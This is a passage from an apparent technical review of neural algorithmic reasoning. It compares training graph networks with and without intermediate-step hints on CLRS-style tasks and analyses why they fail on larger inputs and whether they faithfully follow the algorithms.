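| Insertion sort | 75.28% | 77.29% | 98.74% | 92.70% |
| Binary search | 74.60% | 93.21% | 87.12% | 89.68% |
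| Bellman-Ford | 96.67% | 93.26% | 95.25% | 95.54% |
| Articulation points | 88.93% | 81.97% | 94.55% | 98.45% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.53% | 57.63% | 66.38% | 76.79% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.51% | 40.80% | 42.16% | 72.23% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 78.93% | 83.23% | 91.02% | 93.00% |

The four sorting algorithms weigh heavily in the third column's average. They all have the same answers, so for a network trained without hints they are one task, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's result on it counts four times. On the other thirteen tasks, Hint-ReLIC averages 92.84% and their method 88.65%. In 2023, then, the best method with hints did better than the best method without them on most graph algorithms, but worse on sorting.

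### Traces that keep more nodes busy

If the trouble with hints is that textbook algorithms are sequential, another remedy is to record the trace of a parallel algorithm. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, measure the waste as

node efficiency = operations the algorithm needs / (number of nodes × number of steps)

Bubble sort performs about n² operations one at a time. If each node performs one simple operation per step, a network with n nodes takes about n² steps, and only about 1/n of its node updates do useful work. With 64 items, that is less than 2%. The idle nodes must copy their own values unchanged and ignore every incoming message for thousands of steps without an error.

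Odd-even transposition sort compares many pairs of neighbours at once. In odd rounds it compares the first item with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. In even rounds it starts from the second item.

| Round | Pairs compared | List after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 2, 4 and 3 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 3, 4 and 1 | 2, 3, 5, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 3, 5 and 1 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 |
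| 4 | 3 and 1, 5 and 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2 and 1, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

It needs at most n rounds, so 64 items take 64 rounds, compared with 2,016 comparisons in bubble sort.

Engelmayer and colleagues also replaced binary search with a method that compares every item with the target at the same time. For strongly connected components, they replaced the benchmark's algorithm with one that runs two breadth-first searches from a node, one along the edges and one against them, and groups the nodes that both searches reach into a component. They trained four kinds of network on inputs of up to 16 items and tested them on inputs of 64. The parallel versions trained much faster and scored higher, often by a wide margin.

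The efficiency argument explains the results for searching and sorting better than the result for components. The parallel algorithm for components runs only two searches at a time, and its worst-case efficiency is 1/n, the same as the sequential algorithm's. The improvement on components may come from breadth-first search itself, which even simple networks learn well. All these networks trained on hints, so the experiment is evidence against using sequential traces, but it doesn't test whether a network needs a trace at all.

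### FloydNet with hints and without

*FloydNet* reports the widest paired comparison. Each task has one run with hints and one without, both on an unlimited supply of new examples. The run with hints ran out of memory on nine tasks. The table gives the largest differences among the other 21, at 64 items.

| Task | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.00% | 75.10% |
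| Longest common subsequence | 95.70% | 86.10% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.87% | 74.50% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.50% | 85.15% |
| Maximum subarray | 86.20% | 80.57% |
| Graham scan | 88.80% | 99.63% |
| Segment intersection | 79.10% | 99.90% |
| Quickselect | 52.60% | 80.33% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.20% | 96.20% |
| Binary search | 24.70% | 94.47% |

On these 21 tasks, the runs without hints average 93.13% and the runs with hints 87.86%. Over all thirty tasks, the runs without hints average 94.81%, below the published 96.64%, which uses the hint run on ten tasks. Hints therefore lower FloydNet's scores on average but raise its best overall score, since they help a lot on a few tasks and researchers can leave them out elsewhere. On Dijkstra's algorithm and task scheduling, the published figure uses the hint run even though it scored lower, and taking the better run on both would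 raise the figure to 96.71%.

A user with a new algorithm would have trouble making that choice. FloydNet averages 99.92% at the training size, so validation scores can hardly show which version will do better on larger inputs.

The runs with hints also used the shallower network described earlier and applied it at each step of the trace, while the runs without hints applied theirs once. Some of the losses in the table may therefore come from the smaller network, and some of the gains from the extra rounds of computation.

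The advantage of training without hints is clearer on larger inputs. *FloydNet* reports that runs without hints generally do better on inputs of up to 256 items. It also gives scores for FloydNet and some older networks, including the Pointer Graph Network, on random graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the training size.

| Task, 160 nodes | FloydNet, no hints | FloydNet, hints | Pointer Graph Network, no hints | Pointer Graph Network, hints |
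|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Dijkstra | 99.3% | 75.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 97.6% | 38.9% | 84.6% | 75.6% |
| Depth-first search | 60.6% | 26.4% | 29.9% | 26.9% |

Two other older networks also did better without hints on Dijkstra's algorithm and spanning trees. FloydNet's result on depth-first search is the most informative, because hints had raised its accuracy to 100% at 64 nodes. At 160 nodes, the run with hints predicted only about a quarter of the parents correctly, less than half as many as the run without them.

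### Supervising the state without a fixed schedule

A trace normally specifies exactly what the network should hold at each step. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) use looser supervision in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They repeatedly apply the same block of layers in a transformer, a network that reads a sequence of symbols and uses attention to combine information from all positions.

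The task is arithmetic modulo 23 on a graph of variables, where each variable is either given or computed from others. For example, x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₈₈ = 6 are given. Then x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22 and x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈ = 8 have depth 2, and x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 176, which is 15 modulo 23, has depth 3. A parallel algorithm can compute all variables at the same depth in one round.

At each round t, the training program reads a value for every variable from the carried state and computes

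loss = sum over rounds t, and over variables of depth t or less, of −ln(probability given to the right value)

The loss requires each variable to be correct by a certain round. For example, it penalises the network if x₁₀₁ is wrong after round 3 but does not depend on x₁₀₁ in earlier rounds, so the network can learn to compute it sooner. A standard hint would also penalise the network for computing it early.

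Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on graphs of up to 32 variables and counted a graph as solved only if every value was right. Networks trained on answers alone failed on all but small graphs, even within the training range. Transformers that wrote out the calculation step by step as text were almost perfect up to 32 variables but deteriorated quickly beyond about 40. When training also supervised the state carried between rounds, accuracy declined slowly on larger graphs. Accuracy was almost perfect up to 128 variables once the network also rounded its state to discrete symbols after each round and was trained to recover from deliberately introduced errors.

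This is the clearest recent case in which answers did not suffice, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of supervising the intermediate steps. The repeated-block network trained on answers ran for a fixed number of rounds, while the networks supervised on intermediate steps ran for more rounds on deeper graphs. None of the listed versions combined longer runs and rounding with a loss on answers alone, so the extra rounds may account for some of the difference.

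### Several valid traces

A trace also records only one step when several are equally good. In the earlier graph with edges s–a, a–b, b–c and s–c, a depth-first search from s can go to a or c. The benchmark's trace goes to a, so choosing c counts as a mistake. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* presents GNARL, which treats each step as an action that selects a node. In the example, the training target gives a and c a probability of ½ each. The network picks one, and ordinary code then updates the state, so the next choice depends on the one already made. This avoids the problem Kujawa and colleagues had with depth-first search, where averaging whole trees lost track of which parents belong together.

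GNARL's score is the share of 64-node graphs where its entire solution is one the algorithm could produce under some ordering of the nodes.

| Algorithm | Triplet-GMPNN, one trace | GNARL, all valid next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first search | 24.2% | 100.0% |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4% | 93.6% |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 2.6% | 59.0% |

The task is easier for GNARL in several ways. The code rules out invalid choices and does the arithmetic, so the network never adds two distances itself. On Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm, a run also counts as correct if it reaches a correct solution at any point before a fixed limit, but a user would need a program that recognises correct solutions to take advantage of this. GNARL is also slower, because it takes one action at a time, while a graph network can update many nodes at once. The parallel traces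 of Engelmayer and colleagues go in the opposite direction.

These results come from imitation, with the traces replaced by a set of acceptable next steps. The same set-up also allows reinforcement learning, which needs a reward but no trace. The network solved breadth-first search when it was rewarded for each node whose path length was right. When it was rewarded only for a finished correct solution, one training run succeeded completely and the others failed completely. On Bellman-Ford, no run got more than 40% of the validation graphs right.

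Rewards worked better on minimum vertex cover, where the task is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. No fast exact algorithm is known for this problem. After training on 16-node graphs with rewards alone, GNARL found covers on 1,024-node graphs that were 5.5% smaller than a standard approximation algorithm's. With training to imitate an exact solver, they were 5.0% smaller. On the travelling salesperson problem with 1,000 cities, however, training with rewards gave tours 45.2% longer than the best, while imitation gave tours 11.8% longer.

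### Which tasks and which sizes

For sorting, searching and shortest paths, training on answers alone is enough at the sizes tested so far, as long as the network has a suitable design and plenty of training examples. FloydNet trained without hints (the algorithm's intermediate steps) sorts 64 items perfectly, and on shortest paths its lead over the version trained with hints grows with input size.

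Hints raised FloydNet's scores by 6 to 10 points on algorithms that fill a table, such as longest common subsequence and matrix chain order, but Mohsenvand's general block reaches about the same scores without them. Hints helped FloydNet by more than 5 points on five tasks and by about 2 on activity selection. On all six except depth-first search, the general block scores higher than the hint-trained FloydNet or less than a point below it. The gain from hints therefore depends on the network. Mohsenvand did not train the general block with hints, so nobody knows whether they would improve it further.

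Depth-first search is the strongest case for hints at 64 nodes, but much of their benefit there may come from the extra rounds, since hints make a network run for the length of the trace. Mohsenvand proves that the number of rounds must grow substantially with the size of the graph, unless every efficiently solvable problem has a fast parallel method, which is an open question. The cold block reached 100% at 64 nodes without hints, and it also named every parent correctly at 96 and 128 nodes when it ran for one round per node. A version that encoded the nodes' positions as vectors, instead of only comparing them, was perfect at 64 nodes but not at 128.

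Hints help most clearly in networks whose states are entirely discrete. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* reports that one such design, trained with hints, gets every 64-node breadth-first search right. Mohsenvand reports that the same design trained without hints labels only 79% of the nodes correctly.

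## Why do networks that are right on small inputs fail on larger ones?

A network trained on inputs of 16 items, with or without hints, usually scores close to 100% on new inputs of that size. Inputs of 64 items differ from these in several ways at once. The table gives typical values under the benchmark's original settings.

| What changes | 16 items | 64 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes a pointer can choose from | 16 | 64 |
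| Average degree (edges per node) in a random graph with edge probability 0.5 | 7.5 | 31.5 |
| Average gap between neighbouring numbers in a random list | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| Insertion steps when sorting | 15 | 63 |
| Depth of a breadth-first search (steps to the farthest node) | about 2 | about 2 |

Any of the quantities in the first four rows could cause a drop in the score, while the depth in the last row hardly changes. Finding the cause of a failure takes experiments that change one quantity while holding the others fixed, or that push one much further.

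### More nodes or more edges per node

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, separated size from degree by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of edges. They trained a message-passing network without hints on 100,000 graphs per task. One test raised the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept the degree at 4. Another kept the number of nodes at 32 and raised the degree from 4 to 8. The third doubled both. The table shows the share of correct predictions per node.

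| Algorithm | More nodes | Higher degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.57% | 99.40% | 99.48% |
| Depth-first search | 81.76% | 98.91% | 74.63% |
| Topological sort | 93.76% | 98.56% | 94.30% |
| Prim's spanning tree | 95.33% | 85.72% | 87.02% |
| Kruskal's spanning tree | 61.66% | 51.69% | 49.80% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.51% | 51.98% | 63.84% |

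Networks trained on depth-first search do worse on graphs with more nodes but hardly worse on graphs with more edges, as expected for an algorithm that visits nodes one after another. On the spanning-tree algorithms and Floyd-Warshall, they do worse when the degree rises. On Prim's algorithm, the network got the whole tree right for 53.20% of the graphs with more nodes but only 4.47% of those with a higher degree. This is probably because each node has to find its lightest edge into the tree, and the weights lie closer together when there are more edges. The tests don't fully separate the effects of size and degree, because extra edges also shorten the paths in a graph, and the higher-degree test used networks trained on 32 nodes instead of 16.

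The benchmark's position numbers also change with input size. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network that executed depth-first search perfectly on 16 nodes, then gave it the first quarter of a 64-node graph. That quarter is also a 16-node random graph like those it trained on, but its positions run from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1, and the network failed. Mixing in random positions during training raised the score on maximum subarray from 26.60% to 47.85%, but on depth-first search only from 25.36% to 31.71%, so positions account for a small part of the depth-first search failure.

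Scores at the training size do not show how well a network will do on larger inputs. Several designs scored 100% on finding articulation points in 16-node graphs but between 69% and 88% in 64-node graphs. On matrix chain order, training runs that all reached 99.5% on small inputs scored either about 60% or about 80% on large ones, even when they started from the same parameters. On the bridges task, the large-graph score rose from around 30% to above 90% after the small-graph score had stopped improving.

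### Numbers outside the training range

Larger inputs can also produce larger numbers. *Tropical Attention* (2025) tests this separately, as value generalisation, because a network may handle a longer list and still fail when the list contains values not seen in training.

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) tested how a simplified Pointer Graph Network trained on Bellman-Ford handles distances outside its training range. They lowered the edge probability of the test graphs from 0.5 to 0.25, which makes the shortest paths longer, and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Then they multiplied all the edge weights by a constant below 1, which leaves the shortest paths unchanged but brings the distances back into the training range. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the larger distances had caused the drop, not the sparser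 graphs themselves. The network's error rate rose steadily as predicted distances increased from 0.75 to 1.5, and beyond 1.5 it got every node wrong.

Most nodes that ended with the wrong parent had the correct one at an earlier step. Only about 1% of nodes never had the correct parent. The network usually lost a correct parent when it had to compare two routes of nearly the same length, such as 1.69 and 1.60. Running it for more steps than the algorithm needs also lowered its accuracy.

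Mirjanić and colleagues tried two remedies on Triplet-GMPNN. One shrinks the carried state by 10% at each step to keep it in range. The other replaces the maximum over messages with a softmax, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest, so that training can also learn from the second-largest message. A version with one or both remedies scored highest on 19 of the 30 CLRS tasks, but that compares one baseline with the best of three alternatives. The softmax alone beat the baseline on 15 tasks, the shrinking alone on 10 and the two together on 11, so no version beat it on more than half the tasks. Triplet-GMPNN's better processor had also already removed the range problem on Bellman-Ford, where the network scores above 97% without either remedy.

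### Graphs a hundred times larger

In the CLRS set-up, every node sends a message to every other node, so memory grows at least as fast as the square of the number of nodes. *SALSA-CLRS* uses sparse graphs and sends messages only along the edges of the input graph, which makes it practical to test on graphs of 1,600 nodes, though the networks still train on graphs of at most 16 nodes.

The benchmark covers six algorithms. Four come from CLRS: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest paths and Prim's algorithm, here for the maximum-weight spanning tree. The other two come from distributed computing. Maximal independent set selects nodes so that no two share an edge and no other node can be added. Eccentricity computes the number of steps from a given node to the farthest node.

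The training graphs are all random, with barely enough edges to stay connected. The test sets add Watts-Strogatz and Delaunay graphs. A Watts-Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each node links to its nearest few neighbours, and then a small share of the edges moves to random places. A Delaunay graph connects random points in the plane into a mesh of triangles. The table gives the results for the Pointer Graph Network trained without hints, which was often the best of the three baselines.

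| Algorithm | Random, 16 nodes | Random, 1,600 | Watts-Strogatz, 1,600 | Delaunay, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 98.9% | 80.6% | 40.3% |
| Depth-first search | 74.2% | 25.8% | 21.3% | 35.4% |
| Dijkstra | 99.6% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |
| Maximum spanning tree | 97.3% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| Maximal independent set (F1) | 99.6% | 97.3% | 86.1% | 98.6% |
| Eccentricity (whole graphs) | 100.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

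On breadth-first search with 800 nodes, the three baselines scored 98.0% to 99.3% on random graphs but only 52.7% to 67.1% on Delaunay graphs. The networks can handle more neighbours per node but fail on longer searches. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi drew new graphs from the same generator and measured their depth and degree. Between 16 and 800 nodes, the average depth of random graphs rises only from 2.6 to 4.1 steps, while their average degree rises from 6.4 to 15.1. In Delaunay graphs, average depth rises from 3.3 to 16.6 steps, while average degree rises only from 5.7 to 6.9.

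The same explanation also fits the two distributed algorithms. The number of rounds needed to find a maximal independent set grows only logarithmically with the graph's size, and the scores drop little on larger graphs. The eccentricity of a Delaunay graph grows with the graph's size, and the network never had to produce large values in training.

On random graphs, the baselines again had near-perfect node scores but few fully correct answers. At 800 nodes, they got only 0.2% to 4.6% of breadth-first search trees entirely right.

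### Softmax, close scores and drifting states

Depth and degree describe the inputs on which networks fail. Mohsenvand studied what goes wrong inside networks that use attention and found a separate task that exposes each of three failures.

Attention, as used in FloydNet, turns the candidates' scores into weights. The network first divides every score by a temperature T, so a lower temperature gives more of the weight to the best candidate. Suppose the right candidate outscores every rival by 1 and T is 0.2. It gets 91% of the weight against 15 rivals, 70% against 63, and 3% against 4,095. To keep 91% against 4,095 rivals, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.09. In general, to keep the same weight, the lead divided by the temperature has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Learning scores on small inputs does not ensure that this happens on large ones, and Mohsenvand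 calls the resulting failure dispersion.

The test for dispersion is the card game SET. Each card has four attributes with three possible values, and three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. The network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand, so it has to consider 28 pairs for a table of 8 cards and 66,066 pairs for a table of 364. Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards fell to an average accuracy of 72.0% on tables of 364, and three of the six did no better than guessing. Mohsenvand then replaced the softmax with a maximum, which is its limit as the temperature goes to zero, without changing the networks' parameters. Accuracy rose to 99.8%, which shows that the networks' scores were already right and that the softmax's averaging had caused the errors.

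A network that takes a maximum can still fail on large inputs if its scores are slightly wrong. In the maximum retrieval task, every item has one of ten classes and a priority between 0 and 1, and the answer is the class of the item with the highest priority. Mohsenvand trained softmax networks on sets of at most 16 items and found that they had learned a score that rises with priority but also includes a small fixed offset for each class, between 0.0019 and 0.0060 on the priority scale. With 16 items, the top two priorities are on average 0.059 apart, and the offsets do no harm. With 4,096 items, the average gap is 0.00024, and the network often ranks items by class instead of priority. A simulation that used only the measured offsets predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

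Alternatively, the network can compare priorities directly. For each item, it counts the other items that have a higher priority, and the correct item is the one with a count of zero. The table shows accuracy on sets of 4,096 items for networks trained on sets of at most 16.

| How the network works | With softmax or soft count | Same parameters, read at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a score for each item | 17.6% | 36.3% |
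| Compares priorities, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| Compares priorities, trained with an exact count | not applicable | at least 99.95% |

In a soft count, each rival contributes a number between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. Mohsenvand found that the average contribution differed between classes by 0.001 to 0.003. Over 4,095 rivals, a difference of 0.002 adds up to about 8, while the true counts of the best and second-best items differ by 1. With the exact count, the network stayed above 99.95% accuracy up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs, and it erred only on sets whose top two priorities were equal in the computer's arithmetic.

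Published results on this task are better than Mohsenvand's own softmax runs, with 22.6% for the original softmax network at 4,096 items and 62.7% for the best earlier method. The runs in the first row are therefore a weak benchmark for softmax, but they are good evidence for the cause of the errors because the offsets predict the errors so closely.

The remaining failure, carried error, occurs in networks that pass real numbers from one round to the next. Mohsenvand measured it on depth-first search as a margin, the score of the right parent minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. When the margin is negative, the network picks a wrong parent. In the general block, the margin was about 15 for nodes at the depths that occur in training, but deeper in the search tree it fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, depending on the training run. The version of the cold block that encodes positions as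 vectors passes on only bits, and its margin was 10.0 near the start of the search and 9.1 at depth 63.

The effect is larger on a graph of 250 nodes whose farthest node lies 63 edges from the source, whereas no training graph had needed more than 15. Mohsenvand ran Bellman-Ford networks on it for 71 rounds, and three general blocks found 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 parents. Their accuracy had peaked earlier, in one case after two rounds, and then fell as the state kept changing. The cold block had every parent right from round 63 on and then stopped changing. The comparison favors the cold block, because on this task a fixed rule does its additions, whereas the general block has to learn them.

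### Premature floods

Depth-first search and Bellman-Ford are hard for many networks, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi showed that even on breadth-first search, the easiest task in the benchmark, a network can fit every hint and still fail. They trained a processor of about 200,000 parameters on 6,000 of *SALSA-CLRS*'s small random graphs. At each step, the processor averages over a node's neighbours and updates the node's carried state through a gate. Once the network marks a node as reached, the mark stays. The processor also receives each node's degree, divided by 8, as an input, which breadth-first search does not need.

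The tests used two kinds of deep graph. Mazes have an average degree of about 2 and an average depth of up to about 400 steps. The others are chains of 64 groups of 16 nodes. Every node in a group is linked to every other, and two random edges join each group to the next. These chains have an average depth of 77 steps and are also dense, with a degree of about 15.

With full backpropagation, 17 of 23 training runs produced networks that solved every deep, dense graph. The other six networks were exact for some number of steps, then began to mark nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them. One was right until step 16 and had marked the entire graph by step 17. On the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes too early and none too late. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this failure a premature flood. All six networks reproduced every hint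 at every step of all 6,000 training graphs, and all 23 solved the mazes.

With the gradient cut after each step, none of the 23 runs flooded. But the comparison is small. A paired test gives p = 0.031, or 0.16 after correcting for the paper's eight comparisons, and the true flooding rate with cut gradients could be as high as 12%. Letting the gradient cross just one boundary between steps brought the failures back in 7 of 23 runs.

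The more convincing evidence concerns the cause, because it comes from changing one thing at a time in networks that had already finished training.

| Change during the test, same parameters | Effect on the six flooding networks |
|---|---|
| Reset the carried state to zero every four steps, keep the marks | Five become exact; the sixth floods by step 5 |
| Give every node a degree input of 1, a typical training value | All six become exact |
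| Give the nodes of a maze a degree input of 1.9 | All six flood, marking 90% to 99% of the nodes early |

The flood thus occurs in the carried state, and an unusually high degree input triggers it. Only 0.4% of the training nodes had a degree input of 1.5 or more, while every node in the dense chains had one of at least 1.88, the training maximum. Raising the input further makes the flood start sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps with the input at 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0. Chains of smaller groups, with degrees of 4.0 and 7.5, caused no floods, although they were 68 and 83 steps deep on average.

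The carried state could be counting steps and triggering the flood at a learned number, or it could be drifting towards "reached" under the high degree input. To tell these apart, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi ran the first k steps with a typical degree input and then switched to the true one. A counter would keep counting during those k steps, but a drifting state would flood about k steps late. One network normally flooded at step 16, so with a switch after 32 steps it should have flooded at step 33 if it was counting and at step 48 if it was drifting. It flooded at step 40. By a rule they had fixed beforehand, none of the six networks counted, three drifted and three fell in between.

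Training did not correct this because the training graphs were so shallow. In 99% of them the search ended within five steps, and only 156 of 61,200 nodes were still unreached after step five. Almost all later hints were "reached", so training did not penalize a state that slowly drifted toward that value. Adding 200 dense graphs to the 6,000 removed the failures, as did leaving out the degree input. Adding 2,000 sparse, deep grids did not fully remove them, because one run with full backpropagation still failed on the dense chains.

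This processor also makes errors on shallow graphs if they are dense. On random graphs of 800 nodes, about four steps deep, it found 65% of the parents with full backpropagation and 80% with cut gradients, but on Delaunay graphs of the same size it found all of them. The *SALSA-CLRS* baselines show the reverse pattern, so the kind of growth that reduces accuracy depends on the network as well as the algorithm.

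### Where cutting the gradients does not help

Cutting gradients made the networks less sensitive to the degree input but not immune to it. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed three networks trained this way, and all three also flooded when the degree input was raised to 2.2 or more. In two variants of the processor, cutting gradients did not reliably prevent failure.

| Processor | Failures, full backpropagation | Failures, gradients cut |
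|---|---|---|
| Original, with degree input | 6 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Sum over neighbours in place of the average, no degree input | 15 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| New message added to the old state, in place of the gate | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |

A sum over neighbours grows with their number, so it depends on a node's degree even when the degree is not an input. Nodes in the dense chains have 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 in training. Rescaling the sums at test time as if every node had five neighbours made 17 of the 25 failing networks exact. The size of the sum therefore explains much of the failure, but not all. More than half of these networks also failed in the opposite way, marking nodes late or never, and nobody has explained why.

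Two remedies from earlier research did not fully prevent flooding either. With an added loss on runs that begin from a random later step, five of 23 runs still flooded. When part of the training started from random states, one of 23 flooded.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained the three *SALSA-CLRS* baselines with the benchmark's code. They expected at most one run of each design to flood, because these networks have no degree input, take a maximum over neighbours and do not feed their predictions back. Among the runs that fitted small graphs well, three of seven flooded for the GIN (a standard graph network), one of ten for the Pointer Graph Network and none of eight for the third baseline. Each of the four runs that flooded did so at nearly the same step on dense chains and on mazes. One GIN always flooded at about step 18, and another at about step 39. This looks as if the networks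 were counting steps, but the researchers did not test what information the networks' states hold.

The test sets in *SALSA-CLRS* mostly don't expose the problem, because few of their searches run past step 18. Searches on the 1,600-node Delaunay graphs do, and the GIN that floods at step 18 did so on 199 of the 200 graphs. To catch both kinds of flood, a test needs deep graphs, some of them also dense, and has to check how far from the start the timing stays right.

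### Missing training cases

Training on dense graphs fixed the errors on floods by supplying a case that small random graphs almost never contain. A test set can lack such cases too, and then a network can score well despite failing on them. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network to find bridges, which are edges whose removal cuts a graph into two parts, and it scored 98.69% on the 64-node CLRS graphs. Nearly all the bridges in those graphs lie on chains that hang off the main body, so they built pairs of graphs that each have two dense communities. In one graph a single edge joins the communities and is a bridge, while in the other a second edge also joins them, so the first is no longer a bridge. Guessing would get both graphs right in about 250 of 1,000 pairs, but the network did so in only seven.

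Finding such gaps usually takes a person who studies the errors. Mohsenvand did this to come up with the extra training graphs for strongly connected components, in which groups have several entry points, and then tried to find the missing cases automatically. The procedure randomly changes 16-node training graphs one edge at a time. It keeps a graph when three trained networks disagree about the answer, and the kept graphs make up half of a new training set. In one of these graphs, two networks output the right representative and the third output another entry point of the same group. About a quarter of the disagreements were like this.

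| Training graphs | Official score, 64 nodes | Groups with five or more entry points entirely right | Score at 128 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, plus graphs the networks disagreed on | 97.12% | 88% | 80.0% |
| Standard, plus hand-designed graphs | 98.21% | 92% | 87.4% |

With the standard graphs alone, the cold block scored 90.02% and got 56% of the groups with five or more entry points right. One round of the automatic search closed most of the gap to the hand-designed set at 64 nodes, but less of it at larger sizes. The method can only find mistakes that show up on small graphs and that not all the networks make. Mohsenvand did not run a second round, because the errors that remained at 64 nodes almost never appeared among the networks' disagreements at 16 nodes.

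## Does the network follow the algorithm, and can it be made to?

A network can give right answers on inputs much larger than its training inputs without following the algorithm's steps. Insertion sort takes 15 steps on a list of 16. In the benchmark's standard set-up, every node receives messages from all the others in each round, so a network could find all 16 items' predecessors at once and finish in a round or two. Such a network would be right at any length, but it would not be running insertion sort, whatever hints it had trained on.

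Faithfulness is the degree to which a network's internal steps match those of the algorithm. It matters because tests cover only some sizes and kinds of input, and a network that follows an unknown procedure may fail on others. If every step of the network is a step of the algorithm, the algorithm's proof of correctness also applies to the network. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) name three signs of a faithful network: it is accurate at every input length, it can predict the trace, and it contains a mechanism that performs the algorithm's computation, such as one that picks the neighbour offering the shortest route.

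Each sign is weak evidence on its own. The networks with premature floods reproduced every hint on their training graphs but still failed on deep graphs.

### Sorted lists after three or four steps

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the benchmark's official network on insertion sort and added two measurements, both on lists of 16 numbers.

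Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the answers fell quickly and stayed low, while the loss on the hints swung up and down and barely fell. The network's accuracy in predicting one representative hint, measured at each of the 15 steps, was low throughout.

In their other measurement, early decoding, Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the output decoder after every step instead of only after the last, without changing the run itself. They counted the lists for which the decoder already gave the complete sorted order.

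| Step | Lists already sorted according to the decoder (of 64) | Lists that insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |

Insertion sort finished five of these lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. It finishes a step early when the last item is already the largest, which happens in about one random list in 16. If the network were following insertion sort, its state after step 4 would describe a list with five sorted items and eleven untouched ones. But for half of the lists, the decoder could already read the whole sorted order from the network's state after that step.

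Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and interpret it as shortcut learning. It fits the 2023 finding that a hint-trained network's predicted pointers often did not match its final answer.

The test can't show which procedure the network uses instead. It also doesn't show that the network has finished, because the run continues to the last step either way. The decoder may do some of the sorting, since it scores every pair of items, and Saldyt and Kambhampati noticed a surprising amount of computation in the decoders of such networks. The low hint accuracy is similarly ambiguous, since the state might contain the hints in a form that the hint decoders fail to read.

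The experiment is good evidence that this network doesn't follow the insertion-sort trace. However, the loss curves cover only 1,000 of the benchmark's usual 10,000 training steps, so the hint loss might have fallen later. The experiment also used only lists of the training length, so it is weak evidence that the shortcut causes the errors on 64-item lists.

### Writing the algorithm into the weights

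Another way to judge a trained network is to compare it with one that certainly runs the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati build such networks by neural compilation, which calculates the parameters from a program instead of training them. They use graph attention networks, in which each node takes a weighted average over its neighbours.

Their smallest compiled network for Bellman-Ford has about 500 parameters and keeps four numbers per node: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, its parent's position and its own position. At each step, each node's attention weights select the reached neighbour with the smallest sum of distance and edge weight, and a node without a reached neighbour keeps its old values. For breadth-first search, the network drops the distance and selects the reached neighbour with the lowest position.

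Compiling an algorithm into a network proves that the architecture can represent it, so if a trained network of the same architecture gets it wrong, training is at fault. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of this minimal size from 1,024 random starting points. They averaged 39% on Bellman-Ford, with a best of 59%, and 82% on breadth-first search, with a best of 99.6%. Changing the architecture to make the compiled solution easier to express raised the Bellman-Ford average to 74%, but no run found the exact solution.

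The networks of the usual size, with 128 numbers per node, did better. Over at least 128 training runs per algorithm, their average accuracy on the larger test inputs was 94.82% for breadth-first search and 86.59% for Bellman-Ford. But they predicted only the first steps of the trace well, and their attention weights slightly resembled the compiled ones at the start and then diverged. This was true even of breadth-first search, where the best run scored 99.71%. Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relation between a network's faithfulness and its accuracy. Average accuracy was no lower for either algorithm when the networks were trained without traces (98.74% and 90.14%), which suggests that they made little use of the traces.

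Comparing attention weights is a strict test, because a trained network could carry out the same steps using different internal representations, and the compiled network is only one of many exact solutions. Predicting the trace is a fairer test, because a network that follows the algorithm should be able to do it whatever representations it uses. But Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that a network might keep track of the reached nodes correctly and fail only in decoding them.

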